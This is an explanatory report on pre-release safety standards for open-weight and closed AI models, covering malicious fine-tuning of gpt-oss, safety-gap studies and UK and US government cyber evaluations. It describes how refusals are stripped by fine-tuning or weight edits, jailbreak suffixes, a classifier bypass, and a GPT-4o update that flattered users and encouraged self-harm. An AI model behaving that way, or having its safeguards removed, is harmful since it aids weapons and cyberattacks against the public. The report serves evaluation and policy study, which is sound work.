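# Pre-release safety standards for open-weight and closed AI models

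## What a pre-release test measures and what changes when weights are published

A pre-release safety standard sets out the tests an AI model must go through, and the protections it must have, before its developer lets other people use it. These standards address severe harms, chiefly help with biological or chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Most are companies' own policies. In the second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with such policies, after the number more than doubled that year. Governments have begun to add their own rules.

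Developers release models in two main forms. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the weights, anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people reach it through an app or an API, which lets other programs send it requests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer may publish the weights of an advanced model. Without one, a company could publish the weights of a model that another company would have considered too dangerous to release that way. The best open-weight models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, so it matters whether the same standard can serve for both.

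### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of weights, and predicts the text that should follow. During training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training at hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models. The resulting model is a set of files, and anyone who has them, some code to run them and enough computing power has a working copy of the model. Publishing the files does not make a model open source in the usual sense, because developers mostly withhold the training data and training code.

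Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Users do it to adapt a model to, for example, legal drafting or a minority language. Developers use similar methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but leaves much of what it has learned in place. A prompt worded in a way the training did not cover, known as a jailbreak, can therefore still get the model to give a harmful answer.

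Refusals are a model-level safeguard, meaning they are built into the weights. The developer of a closed model can add system-level safeguards: input and output filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Two products that Anthropic released in June 2026 show how much difference these make. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

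Only safeguards built into the weights come with them when they are downloaded. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but a user can leave them switched off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, still counts such filters as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that build products on the model, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Refusals survive the download, but someone who wants to remove them can do so quickly. The institute reports that a few minutes of training on a few dozen examples can undo current methods of hardening a model by fine-tuning. Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activity to strip out safeguards or add abilities, and tamper resistance is the amount of effort this takes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical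 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering onerous.

Some forms of release fall between open-weight and closed. A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers train a copy of a closed model further without receiving the weights, so tampering is a problem for some closed models too. Developers can also release a model to larger and larger groups and watch what happens before they publish the weights.

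### Capability, propensity and robustness

A test for dangerous behaviour can measure capability, propensity or robustness. Capability is what the model can do, which *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines roughly as what a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Propensity is how readily the model does it when someone asks. Robustness is how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them.

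A biology experiment shows how testers can mistake a model's refusal for inability. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models a task that involves getting DNA orders past the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences, and worded the request to hide its purpose. Three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, refused in every run. Counting refusals as failures gives all three a score of zero, below the human experts' average of 0.22, but this almost certainly understates their capability. Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score on a related task, writing a script for a laboratory robot. The two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, seldom refused anything, so their scores reflect what they can do. A reader of the raw scores might well mistake the open models' greater willingness for greater capability. To avoid this mistake, *ABC-Bench* corrects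 scores for refusals and marks a result as low-confidence where a model refused at least half the time.

The same thing happens with harmless questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports two scores for Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science. It got 93% when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. It got 56% when the testers counted each blocked question as a failure, and fell from second place to 94th. Neither figure measures Fable 5's own capability, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one mostly reflects how cautiously Anthropic had set the classifiers.

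A tester also cannot infer a model's propensity for harmful behavior from its capability. In *BioTIER* (2026), 52 models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of a set of high-risk biology requests. Two models from the same developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly refused 96.4% and 41.1%. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' readiness to take harmful actions was largely unrelated to their general ability.

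High refusal rates are weak evidence of robustness. A model may refuse a request because it resembles those in its training, and *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) warns that good results on plainly worded requests can hide failures when the same intent is expressed in a different style. Bengio and colleagues estimate that sophisticated attackers in 2025 succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts.

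*FUSE* (2026) points out that a test of knowledge alone overstates the danger from a model that would refuse, while a refusal rate alone understates the danger from a model that refuses most requests but gives usable help on the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find in any such test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most a model can do. They can give the model tools, make small changes to its weights, or test a helpful-only version, which its developer has trained or altered not to refuse.

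Which measurement matters most depends on the form of release. For a closed model, all three matter, and robustness tests have to cover the filters and account bans as well as the model. For an open-weight model facing a determined attacker, the published version's refusals offer little protection, and the important measurement is what the model can do once they are removed. Propensity still matters for other users, many of whom will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove anything and will use the model as published.

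### What publication changes

The most important difference is that nobody can take published weights back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which no one could have withdrawn. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can still run it or post it elsewhere.

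Developers can also patch a closed model after release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users on June 12, 2026, after the US government placed export controls on it because of a reported method for bypassing its safeguards. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company loosened the biology filters in August, which had been blocking too many ordinary questions. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but users don't have to switch to it.

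Publishing the weights also ends the developer's monitoring. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that an open-weight model can run on a user's own machine without an internet connection, so its developer cannot see what people ask it. The developer therefore cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to an account.

Publishing a model's weights also lets people modify it without limit. They fine-tune it, compress it, merge it with other models, build it into agents and upload the results, which others modify again. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that an evaluation of the original does not apply to these modified versions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a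 model's safeguards. But it also notes that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk of deliberate misuse among well-resourced groups.

The same openness also has benefits. Outsiders can inspect a published model for flaws and check its developer's claims. Hospitals and firms can run it on their own premises and keep sensitive data there. Researchers who can't afford to train a large model can study one and build on it. Some safety research, such as work on how a model represents concepts internally, needs direct access to the weights. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 report that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

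Defenders gain too, though how much is disputed. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues for wide access to models with strong hacking skills because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can find and fix its faults before release. Saxe concedes that attackers can make an open-weight model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safety training, but still wants American companies to publish more. The argument depends on defenders adopting the tools quickly. It applies better to software, where a fix can go out within days, than to biology, where a countermeasure may take much longer.

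Testing before release matters more for open-weight models because a developer cannot correct an open release afterwards. Bengio and colleagues say that developers of open-weight models should use the methods established for closed models and then test further, because attackers can fine-tune the model and remove its protections. The UK AI Security Institute regards such worst-case testing, with full access to the weights, as a crucial step before an open release.

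### Three meanings of "comparable"

If an open-weight model needs additional tests, holding both kinds of model to one standard could mean several things. The simplest reading is the same test procedure, with identical questions, tools and scoring. Another is the same attacker budget, which is the money, skill, data and time that testers assume an attacker has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that developers write down this profile before they design a test, so that they cannot adjust it later to suit the result. A third reading is the same limit on residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards that will actually operate. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), comes close to this when it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk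 of severe harm".

The three can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model can complete 70 out of 100 dangerous tasks when nothing restricts it, and the standard sets its capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it forbids release, at 50 tasks.

Under the same procedure, testers give the finished model the 100 tasks twice, once through the API and once on a downloaded copy. Each time, it refuses nearly all of them and completes two, so both forms of release pass.

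If a skilled attacker has $5,000 and two weeks, they can fine-tune the refusals out of the downloaded model and complete 68 tasks, so the open release fails. Through the API, they complete 15 tasks using jailbreaks before the company closes their accounts, so the closed release passes.

Whether a release meets a limit on residual risk depends partly on factors outside the model: how many people would try the tasks, how many would succeed, and what else stands between a completed task and actual harm. If the tasks are useless without materials whose suppliers check every buyer, the open release may still fall within the limit. Without those checks, even the closed release may exceed it, because a thousand people may try what only one person tried in the test.

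Each reading has a drawback. Using the same procedure is cheap and easy to repeat, but for an open-weight model it counts a protection that an attacker can remove in minutes. Setting a common attacker budget avoids that problem, but the budgets are hard to compare, since $5,000 buys computing time for attacking an open-weight model and user accounts for attacking a closed one. Residual risk is what the public has reason to care about, but it is the hardest to measure before release. Some developers and researchers narrow the task by counting only marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

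A standard for both forms of release therefore has to settle three questions. The first is how to count the changes other people make to a model after release, since some remove refusals and others add abilities the original never had. The second is which attacker to assume for a closed model, to match the one who fine-tunes a downloaded copy. This could be someone who writes jailbreaks, a customer of a fine-tuning service, or a thief who takes the weights. The third is whether tamper resistance is a fair condition for release. If enough training defeats every safeguard, a strict requirement would keep every dangerously capable model closed, and a lax one would allow the release of models whose safeguards can be removed in a few hours.

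## OpenAI's gpt-oss: training a model for harm before releasing it

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to account for the worst changes others might make after release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove refusals or raise dangerous abilities. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would alter the model before using it.

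gpt-oss comes in two sizes, and the study used the larger, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the High capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy, and whether it would be more capable than the open-weight models people could already download. In biology, a model reaches High when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the novice could get elsewhere. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but gpt-oss was so far from High there that the researchers left it out.

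### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who is skilled in machine learning, has a strong setup for further training, can collect specialist data, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing time. They also assumed the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, since anyone who could would have little need for it.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. They used OpenAI's own system for training reasoning models, so the attacker they simulated had better tools than most real attackers. gpt-oss had already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and the researchers expected improvements in particular areas rather than general ones.

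OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser as it reasoned, and gave it questions from public and in-house collections. In early experiments, it fell furthest short of human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, so they added practice in that. Assembling this material took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

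OpenAI used four main biology tests. One has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Another has long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In the other two, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses unpublished procedures from scientists who had carried them out. Most of the questions across the four tests are harmless and measure the skills of concern indirectly. The long-form questions were the only ones the released model often refused.

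For comparison, the researchers tested a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They present most of the scores in charts. The approximate percentages below come from an automated summary of the paper, PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The expert baselines come from OpenAI.

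| Model as tested | Tacit knowledge | Long-form questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss before malicious fine-tuning | 68 | 0 | 27 | 23 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67 | 63 | 23 | 24 |
| the same, with browsing | 75 | 67 | 26 | 25 |
| the same, with biology training | 76 | 72 | 28 | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, no browsing | 69 | 74 | 24 | 18 |
| Kimi K2, no browsing | 75 | 67 | 15 | 18 |
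| Qwen3 Thinking, no browsing | 68 | 77 | 22 | 17 |
| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | 77 | 72 | 39 | 32 |
| Human expert baseline | 80 | 20 | 54 | 36 |

Removing refusals raised the long-form score from zero to about 63% and left the other three scores almost unchanged. Browsing helped most with tacit knowledge. The specialist biology training then added at most about five points on any test, and the final version still scored well below the experts on troubleshooting.

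The fine-tuned gpt-oss also trailed o3 by about 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6 on TroubleshootingBench. In OpenAI's paper, it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the model card OpenAI published with gpt-oss, o3 scored higher. The three other open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss on the long-form questions, and Kimi K2 nearly matched it on tacit knowledge. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead over all three, even before the extra training.

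SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late to be included. SecureBio also examined the model by hand and in longer tasks. According to the model card, SecureBio found that gpt-oss was less reliable overall than o3 and gave less deep answers.

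OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, and the researchers also tested whether this had made the model worse at biology. They compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without the cut. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data because the models differ in other ways, and we can learn little from it about removing dangerous material more thoroughly. Wallace and colleagues concede that an attacker might still gain something by training gpt-oss on documents that OpenAI's filters had removed.

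OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results in both fields and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either.

### Cybersecurity

The extra training achieved much less in cybersecurity. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, for instance by breaking into a vulnerable program. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a terminal, common security tools, and a browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

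On the professional challenges, the trained version improved by less than the measurement uncertainty and scored 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps. No model completed any of them without hints, and the paper and the model card differ on whether hints helped.

gpt-oss had never refused anything in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing was little use either: the model did not try it in 74% of attempts, and it turned up something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too soon or wasting time on slow commands. The researchers tried other methods, such as training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four points.

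They also estimated what sheer persistence could achieve. Their usual measure counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. To predict the percentage solved with more attempts, they fitted this formula:

100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α adjusts for the tendency of a model's retries to fail in the same way. Under this formula, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. A well-funded attacker may be able to afford that many when using their own machines to search open-source code for flaws. On someone else's live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

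All of these scores are now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a much newer model, had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A year earlier, the best model in the gpt-oss study could not get through a simulated network by itself.

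### Whether the comparison was fair

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scored lower than o3 should be below High too. It made sense to use a helpful-only version of o3, one trained not to refuse, because refusals would have hidden part of what o3 could do. But attackers outside OpenAI did not have this version. Wallace and colleagues treat it as an upper limit on what someone could get from o3 with jailbreaks, or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If real attackers got less than that from o3, gpt-oss added more to their capabilities than the comparison suggests.

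The comparison with other open-weight models errs the other way. The researchers used jailbreaks to get past these models' refusals on the long-form questions, but they did not fine-tune the models or let them browse in the four main tests. Browsing alone can make a large difference. On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about 27% without browsing, according to PaperNotes. Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on R1, scored about 43%.

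The study therefore underestimated the worst case for the rival models, and gpt-oss probably added less to the danger from open-weight models than the scores suggest. This strengthens OpenAI's case for the release. The table can't reliably rank open-weight models by how dangerous they are, because only gpt-oss went through the attack.

Giving every model the same attacker budget would solve this, but Wallace and colleagues did not have the capacity. Few developers would, because it would cost a seven-figure sum per model. Companies also have little reason to pay for attacks on competitors' models, though a government might have reason to.

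### METR's review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) to review its method. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, though METR's table adds up to eight.

OpenAI changed the study in response to some of the advice. It corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA, which had overestimated models' abilities, and reran all the models. It also added the troubleshooting practice after METR recommended training data closer to ProtocolQA.

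METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for its High threshold, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat. OpenAI called its decision "a holistic process" and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. METR describes o3 as close to High because it had beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI used at the time, all except ProtocolQA. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far below High either model was.

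METR reviewed only the method, not whether OpenAI should release the weights, and could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's text. OpenAI had it remove one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

The study also did not cover actors with more resources than it assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker who downloads that model would begin with abilities that OpenAI never tested.

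Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a baseline that shifts over time and made its decision under its own framework, without external oversight. Outsiders reviewed the method but had no power over the decision. Wallace and colleagues also worry about the shifting baseline, warning that a series of open releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach dangerous levels without any one of them looking like a big step.

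### The safety gap

According to Petropoulos and colleagues, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release. A developer cannot test every version people might make. Tse and colleagues say developers should consider a range of possible versions.

It is easier to measure how much dangerous capability the safeguards suppressed. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. They estimate these capabilities by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model complies with by its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge.

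The researchers removed the safeguards from two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They did this either by fine-tuning on 51 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, or by editing the weights directly, which needs no training. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy on the knowledge test.

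Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Suppose both models complied with 5% of requests before someone removed their safeguards and 95% after. The smallest model's score would rise from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. A test of the released versions would show almost no difference between them, although the larger model is much more dangerous once its safeguards are gone.

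Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit left quality about the same, so an attacker could avoid most of that loss.

The estimate is rough because Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless questions, so they may have overestimated the danger from a model that knows the relevant facts but cannot apply them to a dangerous task. The models they tested also had fairly basic safeguards. Still, a recent result suggests that the gap has not closed. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that this newer model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% when the researchers added the same short piece of text to each request, without any training.

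A small safety gap does not prove that a model is safe. In the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss had almost no gap due to refusals because it never refused in the first place. The measure also leaves out any abilities an attacker adds.

### Improvement after release

Some of the methods people will use to improve a published model do not exist when its developer tests it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the methods people had used by then to improve finished models: giving them tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, building programs that guide a model through a long task, picking the best of many answers, and fine-tuning on better data.

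Compute-equivalent gain is a way to compare such different methods. It measures how much more computing power a developer would need for training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount C performs as well with a method as a model trained with a larger amount C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

In one of their examples, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a second model, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 26. Fine-tuning the second model took about 0.05% as much computing power as the original training, although running the whole system took about 200 times as much as getting a single answer. Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined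 had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

These figures are old and imprecise. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors may have chosen benchmarks that suited their methods. Many of the gains applied to only one kind of task, and combining two methods probably gives less than the product of their separate gains. Developers have since built many of these methods into their models. gpt-oss could already reason step by step and use a browser before OpenAI's researchers gave it extra training to make it harmful, which may be one reason that training achieved so little.

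But published weights remain available while the tools around them improve. Someone in 2028 could run a model from 2025 inside a much better agent program, or fine-tune it on data written by a much stronger model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test with the best methods available and treat the result as a lower bound.

They also point out that a developer can accept a smaller margin and test less exhaustively if it monitors how people use the model and can stop a risky use. Only the developer of a closed model can do this, or withdraw the model if it later fails a better test.

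### How large the margin should be

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where protective measures apply at a lower level of ability than the one that causes concern. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model triggered extra protections if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts on at least half the test tasks.

The gpt-oss study gives some idea of how large a margin would need to be. The specialist biology training added about five points at most, so a five-point margin would have covered it. But the product apparently built on R1 scored 16 points higher than R1 alone on one test, and it seems this was mainly because it could browse. A margin to allow for one new tool of similar value would have to be at least 16 points.

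The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 11 points below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench and 26 points below it on ProtocolQA. If these baselines had been the thresholds for release, a required margin of 16 points would have blocked release on the first test and allowed it on the second. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what margin it used, if any.

A fixed number of points is also a crude measure, because ten points may be a small improvement on one test and a large one on another. Compute-equivalent gain could be used instead, though Davidson and colleagues do not propose this. A developer could estimate how a model trained with, say, five times as much computing power would score, and withhold the weights if that larger model would cross the threshold. Developers can often make this estimate from smaller versions of the same model. However, a fivefold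 gain on a mathematics benchmark may not carry over to laboratory work.

The margin should also depend on how the test ended. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as training continues, assumes an attacker who can choose the data, the method and the number of training steps. If the model's dangerous abilities are still improving when the developer runs out of money for the test, the last score is a poor estimate of the worst case, and the margin should be larger.

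A smaller margin is easier to defend if several different methods have stopped helping. Wallace and colleagues found one sign of this in biology, where gpt-oss did not score higher when they had it answer a question many times and took the most common answer.

It is less clear how many years of improvement the margin should cover. Published weights last indefinitely, but attackers will usually switch to a better model when they can. Few would now spend a million dollars improving gpt-oss when stronger open-weight models are free to download. In practice, the margin may only have to last while a model is among the most capable open ones, perhaps a year or two. A margin that short is enough only if the models that replace it are also safe enough. Otherwise, each developer can excuse a small margin by pointing to the next release.

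### What later open releases have reported

Before gpt-oss, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed. Within weeks of OpenAI's study, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability to gpt-oss without reporting comparable tests.

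OpenAI did not repeat the full exercise for its next open release. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models, fine-tuned from gpt-oss, that sort content according to a written policy. OpenAI had added no biology or cybersecurity data, so it decided that the earlier worst-case estimate still applied. This seems reasonable, since an attacker could just as well start from the original gpt-oss. The argument would be much weaker for a version trained on new scientific data, or for one released years later, when attackers had better methods.

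Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends testing the model and considering whether the outside world is ready for it. The company favours staged releases, partly to give defenders time to prepare. A staged release could also reduce the margin a developer needs, because the developer can add new methods to its tests as they appear, before publishing the weights.

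## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2: government tests that compare open and closed models

OpenAI could not fairly rank gpt-oss against other open-weight models, because it had attacked only gpt-oss. A government body can give every company's models the same tests, and two now do this for hacking ability: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026 they published three assessments, one of them jointly, that compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones.

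The open-weight models were Z.ai's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Z.ai had published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability or safeguards.

### A gap measured in months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the months between the release of each open-weight model and the release of closed models that scored about the same.

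The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 require one to three years of experience in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt.

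At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even at release.

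AISI estimates that, overall, the open-weight models were four to seven months behind. The four-month figure comes from the narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from GLM-5.2's result on the network, so the range is not a margin of error. V4-Pro's result on the network implies a lag of more than seven months. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

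In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed models by six to ten months. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

A gap in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched the models from before the jump. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure more credible. But on one of CAISI's benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview.

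### Kimi K3 on the same tests

Moonshot opened access to Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on July 23 in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each based on a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones per task. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

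The institutes did not name the closed models they used for comparison. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives those models' ExploitBench average.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
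| Average step reached on The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, of 10 | not stated | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The size of the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models depends on what a standard counts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 earned about 40% as much credit as the closed models but never produced a full exploit, so it would score zero if only working attacks by the model alone counted. The partial credit matters if the standard is meant to cover attacks that a skilled person could finish from the model's work.

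The most important network result is that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, which the average obscures. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Ten runs are too few to show how reliably it can do this, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation is also easier than most real targets because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that was built in deliberately.

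To place models on one scale, CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The chance that a model solves a task is then:

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

On CAISI's charts, a model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving any given task. If the weaker model has a 10% chance, its odds are 1 to 9, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%.

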